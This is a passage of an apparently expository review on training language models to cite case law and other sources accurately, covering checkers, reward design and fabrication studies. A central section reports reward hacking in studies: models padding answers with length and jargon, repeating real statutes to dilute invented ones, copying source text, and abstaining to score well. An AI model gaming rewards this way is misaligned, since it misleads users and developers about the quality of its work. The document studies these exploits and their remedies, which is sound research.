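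Case law is a much poorer fit. Mata's lawyer wanted to know whether an airline's bankruptcy pauses the two-year limit. The article doesn't address bankruptcy, so the lawyer needed court decisions. A program could use a decision only after someone had read it and written its holding in the formal language. This takes the same judgment as the support check, but lawyers would make it only once per decision and could review it before training began. They would also have to record which courts each decision binds and whether a later decision overruled it. Because there are millions of American decisions, the encoded share would stay small for a long time, and the program could only return "unknown" for the rest.

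## How models exploit a reward for citations

Even with a perfect checker, a developer has to turn its results into a score, and a model can raise many such scores without citing any better. In programming tasks, researchers can study this kind of behavior by planting a loophole and seeing whether a model uses it. Naboulsi explains that they can't do the same with citations, because any model asked for support can write a well-formed reference. Researchers therefore have to train a model on a citation reward and examine what it writes. Two studies of legal models did this, one rewarding the number of citations without checking them and the other rewarding the share that were real.

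### A reward for looking like a lawyer

In *Better Call Reward*, Subramanyam Sahoo and Justin Shenk deliberately built a flawed reward. It is a weighted sum of an answer's citations (weight 1.0), legal jargon (0.7) and length in words (0.3). Each is measured in standard deviations from the untrained model's average, capped at three. The reward does not depend on whether the cited cases exist or whether the answer is right.

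One experiment used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on 476 yes-or-no questions from LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks. The model was instructed to end with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No".

On 320 test questions, citations per answer rose from 0.056 to 0.609, jargon terms from 0.094 to 1.075, and length from 107 to 193 words. Accuracy fell from 50.0% to 7.2% because the share of properly formatted answers fell from 90.0% to 10.9%, and an answer without the final answer line earned no credit. In one example about a consumer contract, the untrained model correctly wrote only "Answer: Yes", while the trained model wrote 203 words about the clause and gave no answer.

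When the trained model gave an answer, it was right 65.7% of the time, up from 55.6%. But this figure is based on only about 35 answers, and on a separate set of 84 questions, accuracy on answered questions fell from 54.2% to 20.0% (one right out of five). The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether the model's legal reasoning changed.

Citations had the largest weight in the reward, but length grew by 1.84 standard deviations and citations by only 0.56. This is probably because GRPO can only reinforce differences within a group. Length varies in every group, but if at most 5.6% of answers contain a citation at the start of training, at least 63% of groups of eight contain none, assuming the answers are independent.

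### The 256-token limit

One of Sahoo and Shenk's two explanations for the missing answers is that the model learned to avoid committing itself. They support it with a proof that never committing is optimal under this reward, because an answer can be equally long and full of citations with or without the final line. But this shows only that the final line doesn't affect the reward. A bare "Answer: Yes" scores badly only because it is short.

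The second is that the model's answers hit the length limit. No answer could be longer than 256 tokens, in training or in testing, but the length reward kept growing up to about 308 words, which is more than 256 tokens can hold. The model could get more reward by using all 256 tokens, and the limit then cut off the answer line, which the prompt had placed last. The average answer grew from 136 tokens at step 5 to about 250 over the second half of training, and ended at exactly 256.

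The researchers can't separate these explanations, because either would produce text that runs to the limit without an answer. Testing the trained model with a higher limit would help, since the answer lines should reappear if the limit was the cause and stay missing if the model had learned to avoid answering. Sahoo and Shenk left this test to future work. Given the lengths, truncation is the more likely cause of most of the collapse, but the reward encouraged the collapse either way.

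They propose several remedies but tested none. The prompt could ask for the answer first, and the length reward could stop growing well below the limit. They also suggest a penalty for leaving out the answer or a bonus for getting it right. A bare "Answer: Yes" scored about −1.1, while answers late in training averaged about 1.0, so a short correct answer would need a bonus of more than 2 to match them.

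### The audit of case names

Sahoo and Shenk also examined the cases the model cited on the 84 questions. A program found 2 distinct case names before training and 12 names, 8 of them distinct, after training. All 12 passed a structural check.

This check is very weak. A bare case name passes if each party's name has at least three characters, so "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines" would pass. A citation with numbers needs a known reporter, a volume from 1 to 600, a page no higher than 9,999 and a year from 1789 to 2025. The false version of *Zicherman* at 516 F.3d 1237 is within these limits. The real *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*, at 995 F.2d 346, fails because its volume number is too high.

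Passing the check is therefore no evidence that a case exists. Sahoo and Shenk do not report looking the cases up in a database, so the number of fabricated cases is unknown. The most frequent name, "Boxx v. Long", appeared five times, which suggests a memorized string. "Bowers v. Hardy" resembles *Bowers v. Hardwick*, a real Supreme Court decision. "Shoe v. Washington" is probably the real *International Shoe v. Washington*, because the program keeps only one word per party.

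One recommendation is to reward only citations that appear in a case database. If the database is reliable, the model would get no reward for citing an invented case, but it could still increase its reward by padding its answers with real ones.

### Raising the share of real statutes by repetition

In *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs*, Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled test of a reward that does check citations. The reward is the share of statute citations in the model's reasoning that are authentic, or 0 if the reasoning cites no statutes. As with HIPO, a citation counts as authentic only if its name, number and wording match a real provision.

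The researchers started from a Qwen3-8B model that had been through SFT on Chinese legal cases, and trained two versions with reinforcement learning. Both versions kept the main rewards, which follow the benchmark's own measures. Ordinary GRPO also kept the authenticity reward on throughout, while the other version used a schedule that could switch it off:

| Measure | SFT only | Ordinary GRPO | Scheduled version |
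|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticity reward | 0.542 | 0.934 | 0.761 |
| Statute score | 0.667 | 0.669 | 0.681 |
| Citations per answer | 3.18 | 12.46 | 4.27 |
| Mentions per distinct correct statute | 1.21 | 4.87 | 1.48 |

The statute score is an F1 score that counts each statute once. It hardly changed under ordinary GRPO, although the authenticity reward rose by 0.39. Citations per answer and mentions per correct statute both rose about fourfold, so the model was mostly citing the same statutes more often.

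Repetition raises the reward by diluting the false citations. An answer with three real citations and one invented one scores 3/4, or 0.75. If the model repeats the real ones four more times, the score is 7/8, or 0.875, although the invented citation is still there. With $r$ real citations, $f$ invented ones and $k$ repeats of real ones, the score is

$$\frac{r+k}{r+k+f}$$

which approaches 1 as $k$ grows. An answer with one invented citation reaches 0.95 once it has 19 real mentions, even if they all name the same statute.

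The averages allow a rough estimate of how much of the rise in reward came from dilution. Before reinforcement learning, about 1.46 of the 3.18 citations per answer failed the check. If that number had stayed the same while total citations grew to 12.46, the reward would have reached 0.88, most of the way to the actual 0.934. The remaining rise implies that failed citations fell to about 0.8 per answer. By the same estimate, the scheduled version had about 1.0, so it padded its answers less but may not have cited fewer false statutes. These estimates treat the average share of citations that passed in each answer as the share that passed across all answers, and a failed citation may be a misquoted real statute.

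Some repetition is normal, because a long legal argument may cite the same article several times. But almost five mentions of each correct statute, with no real gain in the statute score, suggests that the reward caused the repetition. The scheduled version's higher statute score is weaker evidence, because the researchers report only one figure for each version and the difference between 0.669 and 0.681 could be chance.

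### How the schedule retires a reward

Hu, Xiao and colleagues keep the main rewards on throughout training and treat others as temporary aids. Their full method has six of these auxiliary rewards, covering format, style, authenticity and whether the cited statutes support the conclusion. Only one is on at a time, and authenticity was the only one in the controlled test. The schedule works like this:

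1. Every 100 training steps, a program scores the model on a development set, which is separate from both the training questions and the final test.
2. After at least four evaluations, the program retires the auxiliary reward if the best development score has risen by less than 0.0005 over the last four.
3. It restores the best checkpoint from the period when that reward was on, including the state of the optimizer (the program that adjusts the weights).
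4. It switches on the next auxiliary reward. After the last one, training continues with the main rewards alone.

If the development score peaks at step 300 and doesn't improve again, the program retires the reward at step 700 and restores the model from step 300. This discards 400 steps of training, along with any habit of repeating statutes that the model picked up during them. With six auxiliary rewards and a target of 3,000 steps, the program may have to rerun up to 2,400 steps.

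The schedule limits padding because repetition doesn't improve the statute score. It doesn't fix the authenticity reward, and citations per answer still rose from 3.18 to 4.27. Stopping ordinary GRPO at its best checkpoint might have worked as well, but the controlled test didn't include that comparison.

In a separate test of the full method, restoring checkpoints did seem to help. The average benchmark score was 0.7786 with the full schedule and 0.7718 without restoring. Using all six auxiliary rewards at once gave 0.7671, slightly below the 0.7684 from the main rewards alone.

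For American case law, a developer would first need a development score that the model can't inflate. Chinese judgments list the statutes the court applied, but an open-ended request for legal authority doesn't come with a list of correct answers.

### Other exploits and their remedies

A reward that checks citations leaves other loopholes. Some have appeared in training, while others are only expected:

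| Exploit | Observed in training? | Remedy | Has anyone tested the remedy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citing more, whether or not the sources exist | Yes, in law | Equal citation counts in each preference pair | Only a similar rule for length |
| Repeating real citations | Yes, with statutes | Counting each source once | Not as a replacement for the flawed reward |
| Citing nothing | Expected for citations, seen with general facts | A recall term | Used with statutes, but not tested separately |
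| Citing only famous cases | Expected | A recall term that includes obscure cases | No |
| Citing real but irrelevant cases | Expected for citations, seen with general facts | A support check | A relevance check, with general facts |
| Hiding an invented case among relevant real ones | Expected | A fixed penalty for each fabrication | Only on questions with a single answer |

**Citing nothing.** Ovcharov gives an answer with no citations a perfect score of 1. His averages exclude such answers, but a model trained on the score could get a 1 every time by citing nothing. Hu, Xiao and colleagues avoid this by giving such answers 0, but an honest abstention then scores no better than an answer with only invented statutes. In the TruthRL experiments on general facts, a model abstained on nearly everything when a strict grader rejected many correct answers.

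A recall term rewards an answer according to how many of the correct authorities it includes, so an answer that cites nothing gets no reward from this term. The F1 reward in the Thai experiment includes a recall term, but the study did not test it separately. Recall can also encourage padding. *AffectGPT-RL* (2026) describes an emotion-recognition model that learned to list many emotions because each extra word improved its chance of matching the reference answer. The researchers then penalized answers longer than the reference. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also penalizes long or redundant answers.

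A model can exploit a reward for citations by citing only famous sources. Ovcharov (2026), in *Automatic Construction of a Legal Citation Graph*, found that citations in Ukrainian court decisions follow a power law, in which a few articles receive an enormous share of citations and some are cited in millions of decisions. Such sources are safe to cite because the model is more likely to have memorized them and a checker's incomplete database is more likely to include them.

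*ATTRICITE* uses a stricter reward for citing scientific papers. The model gets the reward only if it chooses the paper that the original passage cited, so it gains nothing by choosing a famous but irrelevant one. The disadvantage is that it also gains nothing by choosing a different paper that supports the passage equally well.

**Citing real but irrelevant cases.** The best evidence comes from *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025), which rewarded long answers for the share of their statements that web searches supported. In an early experiment, when asked "Who is Leon Wildes?", a model replied that he was an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. A legal model could similarly answer a question about an airline's bankruptcy by citing ten real decisions on lost baggage.

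They tested a remedy by adding a relevance term, for which a language model judged whether an answer was better than one from a reference model. A separate judge then compared the trained model's answers with those of the original:

| Reward | Supported statements | Correct facts per answer | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Share of supported statements | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
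| Share, plus number of correct facts | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Share, plus relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

Rewarding the model for stating more correct facts improved both factual measures but made its answers worse, because it added general statements that had little to do with the question. The relevance term reversed the loss of quality and lowered accuracy by less than two points. This is good evidence that a relevance check can help, though no one has shown this for legal citations.

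A model can also exploit a support check. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write long research answers from web sources. Their paper, *DR Tulu*, gives the example of copying retrieved text word for word to raise citation precision. A copied sentence matches its source but may not answer the question. To counter such exploits, they have a language model read the sampled answers during training and write new scoring rules, including penalties for the tricks it detects. This can catch exploits that nobody predicted, as long as the language model detects them.

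**Citing more to look better sourced.** Giving both answers in a preference pair the same number of citations can remove the reward for citing more. Naboulsi's surface-feature model did little better than chance on such pairs. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues similarly kept the lengths of the two answers within about 10% of each other in DPO, because factual answers tend to be shorter and the model would otherwise learn to write less. They found that this helped, but they give no figures for training without it.

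### Scoring the same answers in four ways

A worked example shows what each remedy changes. Suppose a question has three relevant authorities, A, B and C. X is an invented case, and D, E, F and G are real but irrelevant. The last column gives 1 point for each distinct relevant case and takes away 3 for each invented one, which follows the threshold rule at 0.75:

| Answer cites | Share of real mentions | Same, counting each source once | F1 | Fixed penalty |
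|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| A | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| A, B, C, X | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0 |
| A, B, C, X, and four repeats of real cases | 0.875 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0 |
| A, B, C, X, D, E, F, G | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.55 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Counting each source once removes the benefit of repeating a citation, but the model can still offset an invented case by adding irrelevant real ones. F1 prevents both tactics. However, it gives a higher score to an answer with three relevant cases and an invented one (0.86) than to an answer with a single relevant case (0.50), although a lawyer would much rather file the second. The fixed penalty gives the second answer the higher score.

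The fixed penalty also stays the same however many other cases the answer cites, so removing X always raises the score by 3. When the reward is the share of mentions that are real, removing X raises the score by 0.25 in an answer with four citations but by only 0.125 in one with eight.

Both F1 and this penalty depend on which cases are relevant. A developer needs an answer key or a support check to determine that, because an existence check only shows that a case is real. If the support check wrongly accepts D, citing D earns a point, and training will push the model toward whatever kind of irrelevant case the check tends to accept.

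## Whether factuality tuning works outside law

Researchers have trained models on automatically checked facts since 2023, mostly with biographies and answers to general questions. A program can check these against Wikipedia or web search results, which is much easier than checking a case citation. These studies therefore show what this kind of training can do when the checker is fairly good.

Training can raise the share of a model's claims that are true without giving the reader any new true information. Suppose an answer makes 10 true claims and 10 false ones. If training teaches the model to leave out five of the false claims, the share of true claims rises from 50% to 67%. If it teaches the model to make only the safest of the true claims, the share rises to 100%. A lawyer looking for a precedent needs the model to replace a false claim with a correct one, and the share alone doesn't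 show whether it has done so.

### Preference pairs from checked biographies

In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) used DPO to train two 7-billion-parameter models, Llama 1 and Llama 2. For each of 296 well-known people, they sampled ten short biographies from Llama 1. GPT-3.5 split each biography into individual claims, and a small model checked every claim against the person's Wikipedia article. In each pair of biographies of the same person, the one with the higher share of supported claims became the chosen answer. Ten biographies make 45 pairs, so the full set had up to 13,320 pairs. The researchers built a similar set from questions about 150 medical conditions.

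A second version used no reference text. GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, and Llama 1 answered it 20 times. The claim's score was the share of those answers that agreed with the most common one. This measures the model's confidence, so an error that the model repeats in most of its answers gets a high score.

The table shows the average number of claims per answer, for people and conditions that were not in the training data:

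| Model | Training | Biographies: correct | Biographies: wrong | Medical: correct | Medical: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | SFT | 13.8 | 12.2 | 10.8 | 6.3 |
| | DPO, Wikipedia check | 14.8 | 3.8 | 10.9 | 4.5 |
| | DPO, confidence | 10.6 | 2.9 | 12.3 | 6.9 |
| Llama 2 | SFT | 12.2 | 5.2 | 11.8 | 6.8 |
| | DPO, Wikipedia check | 17.1 | 2.0 | 12.5 | 3.5 |
| | DPO, confidence | 11.3 | 2.1 | 11.4 | 4.8 |

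Tuning with the Wikipedia check reduced wrong claims and increased correct ones in every comparison, although two of the increases were tiny. Tuning with the confidence score mostly made the models say less, but on medical questions it led Llama 1 to make more correct claims and more wrong ones.

The increase in correct claims is surprising because the pairs contained only text that Llama 1 had written, and the models were tested on people who weren't in those pairs. The models probably learned to favor the kinds of claims they usually get right. Unlike a memorized fact, this preference can carry over to new topics.

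Paid evaluators confirmed the improvement for Llama 1, rating 58% of the claims in its biographies accurate before DPO and 85% after. The automatic checker rated 92% accurate after DPO, so it somewhat overstated the trained model's accuracy. The gains were smaller when Tian and colleagues started from the chat version of Llama 2, which had already been through ordinary preference training. Its wrong claims fell from 6.4 to 4.1 per biography, and only from 5.5 to 5.3 per medical answer.

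### When better examples make a model worse

Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, tried what looks like an obvious improvement. Llama 2 7B writes more accurate biographies when it has retrieved documents to read, so they used those biographies as the chosen answers and the model's unaided ones as the rejected answers. They then tested the trained models without documents:

| Llama 2 7B | Correct claims | Wrong claims | Share correct |
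|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 14.4 | 22.0 | 39.1% |
| No training, with documents | 18.6 | 15.9 | 55.4% |
| SFT on its own answers | 13.4 | 21.8 | 37.9% |
| SFT on answers written with documents | 13.5 | 23.7 | 35.7% |
| DPO, both answers its own | 15.4 | 20.7 | 41.6% |
| DPO, chosen answer written with documents | 12.7 | 34.9 | 23.5% |

The pairs with the most accurate chosen answers produced by far the worst model. Lin and colleagues suggest that the chosen answers contained facts the model didn't know, so it learned to give unfamiliar details and made them up. This agrees with Gekhman and colleagues' earlier finding that fine-tuning on unknown facts encourages false answers. The experiment doesn't isolate that cause, because the two kinds of biography probably also differed in style, and DPO may have amplified the difference.

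This is a serious concern for anyone building citation pairs, because using a real case from a database as the chosen answer and the model's own invention as the rejected one creates the same kind of pair. HIPO did this with Chinese statutes and still improved, but those statutes are far easier to memorize than case law.

*FLAME* also measured how ordinary fine-tuning affects the factual accuracy of Llama 2 70B. Before fine-tuning, the model made 15.3 correct and 13.5 wrong claims per biography when given five example biographies to imitate. After SFT on 3,200 human-written answers to general requests, it made 21.1 correct and 26.8 wrong claims. DPO for following instructions then raised these to 24.6 correct and 35.0 wrong, and made the biographies 22% longer. Meta's chat version of the model did worse still, with 23.4 correct and 43.6 wrong. Several of the researchers worked at Meta, so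 the paper is partly a developer's evaluation of its own model.

Their remedy first uses the model to identify requests that call for facts. For those requests, SFT uses answers sampled from the model before fine-tuning instead of human-written ones. The DPO stage adds pairs of the model's own answers, ranked by a program that checks claims against retrieved text. The resulting model made 25.9 correct and 28.5 wrong claims per biography, and its answers to general requests were about as good as those of the ordinary DPO model. For the little-known actress Marianne McAndrew, it wrote a shorter biography with fewer errors. The method reversed much of the harm from ordinary DPO, but the model still made twice as many wrong claims as before any fine-tuning.

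Newer work has mostly replaced DPO on a fixed set of pairs with reinforcement learning, and Llama 1 and 2 are long out of date. The warning about unfamiliar facts still matters, and one later method builds on a similar idea. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* collects claims from the model's own answers before training, verifies them, and then rewards the model during training for including the true ones, so the reward covers only facts the model could already produce.

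### Rewards from web searches

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues at Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B with GRPO and a reward based on web searches. A 70-billion-parameter Llama extracted the claims from each answer and compared them with Google results. The original checker took about two minutes per answer. The researchers cut that to under five seconds by running the steps in parallel, but the checker alone needed 32 high-end graphics processors.

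When the reward included the relevance term described earlier, unsupported claims fell from 22.1 to 10.8 per answer and supported claims rose, so the improvement didn't come from saying less. The researchers measured detail but not refusals, so the figures don't show whether the model declined more questions.

SFT followed by DPO raised the share of supported claims to 67.8%, almost the same as GRPO's 68.1%. However, a judge preferred its answers to the original model's only 37.8% of the time, compared with 54.4% for GRPO. The GRPO reward included a relevance term that the DPO pairs lacked, and without it GRPO won 43.5% of comparisons. About two thirds of the gap therefore comes from the relevance term rather than from reinforcement learning.

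All these figures come from Meta's tests of its own model. The final evaluation checked claims with the same method as the training reward, although with different models, and nobody checked the answers by hand. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues cite the cost of manual checking, which an earlier study put at $4 per answer.

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, used a simpler reward. Before training, they saved up to ten web pages for each question. A 32-billion-parameter model then compared each whole answer with the eight most relevant passages. The answer earned 1 if the checker found no contradiction and 0 if it found any. The researchers, at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, compared this binary reward with other methods on Qwen3 8B:

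| Training | False claims in long answers | Wrong answers to short questions | General quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| SFT | 60.9% | 60.2% | 55.7 |
| DPO | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 |
| GRPO, share of supported claims | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| GRPO, binary reward | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

The quality score comes from a language model that judges answers to ordinary requests. Rewarding the share of supported claims lowered this score by 12.5 points because the trained model learned to make true but vague or irrelevant statements. The binary reward avoided nearly all of that loss.

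Most of the improvement came from making fewer claims or declining to answer. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. False claims therefore fell from about 21 to 5. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, the trained model declined 55.2% of the time. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 22.3% to 40.2%, but these figures imply that correct answers fell from about 20% of all questions to 18%.

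Chen, Asai and colleagues also made the model guess on every PopQA question. It was right 20.2% of the time before training and 20.6% after, so training had made it more selective without helping it find more right answers. The paper's abstract gives the drop in wrong answers as "44.4%" on PopQA and "21.7%" on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. These are percentage points. Wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8% on PopQA and from 50.0% to 28.3% on GPQA.

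The reward gives "I don't know" the same 1 point as a correct answer, whereas TruthRL scores abstention lower. This weakness matters for citations because a model that always declined to answer would earn full reward, and only the KL penalty discourages that. When the researchers made the penalty too weak, the model wrote very short answers that said little. A developer using this reward would have to control caution indirectly, through the strength of the KL penalty, instead of choosing how much to deduct for a false citation.

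A reward that gives 0 for any error also treats an answer with one false claim the same as an answer with twenty. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) scores each sentence of a model's reasoning on whether the evidence supports it, in addition to rewarding a correct final answer. The model can then learn even when every answer in a group contains a mistake, but this brings back partial credit, which models have exploited in other experiments.

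### Training models to cite scientific papers

The rewards so far apply to statements of fact. Most work on scientific references lets the model search, so the model learns to find and choose papers.

Shao and colleagues included a citation reward in *DR Tulu*, their system for writing research reports. Part of the reward is the share of cited sources that are among the passages the model retrieved. Each source counts only once, so the model can't raise this share by repeating real citations, as the Chinese statute model did.

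The other part checks support, with a language model as the judge. Each cited claim gets a recall score of 1 if the cited passages fully support it, 0.5 if they partly support it and 0 if they don't support it at all. A claim without a citation gets 1 if the judge decides that it needs none and 0 if it needs one. Adding an invented source to a claim that needs no citation therefore doesn't raise the score.

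A citation reward can also check much less than it appears to. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026) trains models to write peer reviews and replies to them. Its citation reward starts at +1 if the in-text citations exactly match the reference list and −1 if they don't. An invented paper that appears in both places would pass this part of the reward.

*ReCite* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows what work remains after search has ruled out invented papers. The system uses three copies of Qwen3 4B. The first marks where a paragraph needs a citation, and the second writes search terms. The third searches Semantic Scholar, a free index of papers, and picks a result after comparing its title, abstract and other details with the claim. If nothing fits, it rewrites the search terms and tries again. The researchers used GRPO only for the search-term model and SFT for the other two.

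*ReCite* was tested on 200 paragraphs from computer science papers, with the original citations removed. Its F1 score was 89.7% for placing citations, but only 39.2% for also naming the right paper. The best general model tested, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored 33.1% on the second measure. The basic version of *ReCite* had already scored 36.3%, so the final training stages added less than three points.

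This score is probably too harsh because, like the *ATTRICITE* reward, it accepts only the paper that the original author cited. Still, a system that can only cite real papers often fails to pick the expected one. Like GopherCite, these systems prevent invented citations by restricting what the model can cite, and most of the remaining errors come from choosing the wrong source.

A model can also learn to name sources from memory. In *Cite Pretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) continued pretraining two Qwen2.5 models on text that links facts to a fixed identifier for each source document. Their fuller version beat a simpler one on every citation task, by up to 30.2 percentage points of citation precision. Precision kept improving when they used 16 times the original amount of text. This is evidence that a closed-book model can learn to name correct sources more often, but the method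 adds knowledge through pretraining and doesn't use preference pairs. For case law, it would require a lot of extra text about each obscure decision.

None of these experiments rewards a closed-book model for naming papers that exist. Such an experiment would be the closest to the original idea for case law, and free indexes of scientific papers would make it fairly cheap to run.

### How often current models invent medical references

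In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested commercial and open models without web search. They took 69 passages from biomedical papers, removed one reference from each, and asked the models to supply it. They looked up each title the models gave in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar, and counted a reference as fabricated if its title matched no paper.

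Across all 26 models, 55.4% of responses were fabricated. For the five models released in 2026, the rate was 35.3%. In another 12.0% of all responses, the title was real but no working identifier led to that paper. Some of these would also count as fabricated under the definition used for case law here, because they paired a real title with the identifier of an unrelated paper.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, 10.2%, but it declined to give a reference in 52.1% of responses. When it did answer, 21.3% of its references were fabricated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a fabrication rate of 13.0% and declined less than 3% of the time.

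Whether Sonnet or Opus is better depends on how harmful a false reference is. Suppose a real reference earns 1 point, a refusal earns 0, and a fabricated reference loses $k$ points. Sonnet gave a real paper with a working identifier in 76.6% of responses, while Opus did so in at most 37.7%. Opus scores higher only if $k$ is about 14 or more, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of about 0.93. A court filing could justify a threshold that high, but many everyday uses wouldn't. This calculation ignores errors in the authors' names, which were common in Sonnet's references.

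Topaz and colleagues tested finished products, so their results can't show whether Anthropic trained Opus 4.8 to decline. They also didn't check whether the real papers supported the passages. For 50 of the 69 passages, the removed reference was a fabrication that had appeared in print, so there was no real original reference to recover.

Their results do show how much model size matters. Qwen3 8B, which improved so much with the binary reward, gave a real paper with a working identifier in only 0.9% of responses. The 235-billion-parameter version managed 12.9%, and Claude Opus 4.6 managed 77.6%. A reward for caution would leave the small model with almost nothing to cite. It could be much more useful in a large model that already gets most references right, but the training experiments on claims and references described here all used models with at most 70 billion parameters.

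Web search reduces fabrication but doesn't eliminate it. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that models with search still fabricated 3% to 13% of the web addresses they cited. That range isn't directly comparable with the medical results because it is a share of web addresses and comes from different questions.

Fabrication rates are hard to compare because studies count different errors and use different models and prompts. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) found published rates from 18% to 95%, depending on the model and how researchers asked for the references. The number of references requested seems to matter less. *GhostCite* (2026) asked 13 models for 10, 20 or 30 references at a time and found no consistent effect on the rate. Training a model to give fewer references may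 therefore reduce the number of false ones without lowering the share that are false, unless the model learns which ones to leave out.

### What carries over to case law

In the training experiments on general facts, the models got better at leaving out false claims, and in some experiments they also made more correct ones. Abstention should carry over best to case law, because the model doesn't have to produce the right citation. It only needs a signal like the one Naboulsi's probe found in a small model. Naboulsi also found that asking for citations raised fabrication in law, science and medicine, so the tendency to invent sources doesn't seem specific to one field.

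The increase in correct claims is less likely to carry over. A biography can include many different facts, and a model that is unsure of a birth date can mention a famous book instead. A case citation leaves much less freedom, because no vaguer version of "516 U.S. 217" would still be useful. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* notes that titles are the most accurate part of scientific references, while volume and page numbers are error-prone. Case citations depend heavily on those numbers.

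The checkers differ even more:

| | General facts | Scientific papers | American case law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free sources for checking | Wikipedia and web pages | Several large indexes | CourtListener and other collections with gaps |
| Identifier | None | Often a DOI or PubMed number | Volume and page, or a commercial database number |
| Text for a quick support check | Encyclopedia article | Abstract | Usually the opinion itself |
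| Later changes to check for | Outdated facts | Retractions and corrections | Reversals, vacated decisions and overruled precedents |

Free indexes let researchers check scientific references on a large scale. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) used Crossref, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar in an audit of ten models that produced 69,557 citations. These indexes are also incomplete, but a paper missing from all three is much more suspicious than an unreported trial court decision missing from CourtListener.

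For this reason, the choice between looking for support and looking for contradictions matters more in law. The reward used by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues credits only claims that the search results support, so it would penalize citations to real decisions that the search missed. The reward used by Chen, Asai and colleagues looks for contradictions instead, so an answer citing an invented case with an invented Westlaw number could earn full reward, because the citation may contradict nothing in the retrieved pages. A legal version would have to treat such a citation as unknown, or require the model to cite only decisions whose text the checker has.

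Legal claims also need stricter support than biographical ones. A biography is accurate if its claims are true, whichever source the reader checks. A brief must cite a decision that states the rule, comes from a court whose rulings matter in the case, and remains in force. A legal claim can therefore be true while its citation is useless. Ovcharov points out that SaulLM, a language model for law, learned from preferences that a stronger model generated, with no check against legal sources. Tian and colleagues, by contrast, had a text against which to check each claim in their biography pairs.

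Judicial opinions are useful for this training because judges cite authority for nearly every legal point. A developer could remove a citation from an opinion and reward the model for finding the missing case, much as *ATTRICITE* does with scientific papers. Judges often add a short note in parentheses on what the cited case held, which could help in checking whether the case supports the point. The model would still get no reward for finding an equally good case that the judge didn't cite, and the developer would have to check each case's later history separately.
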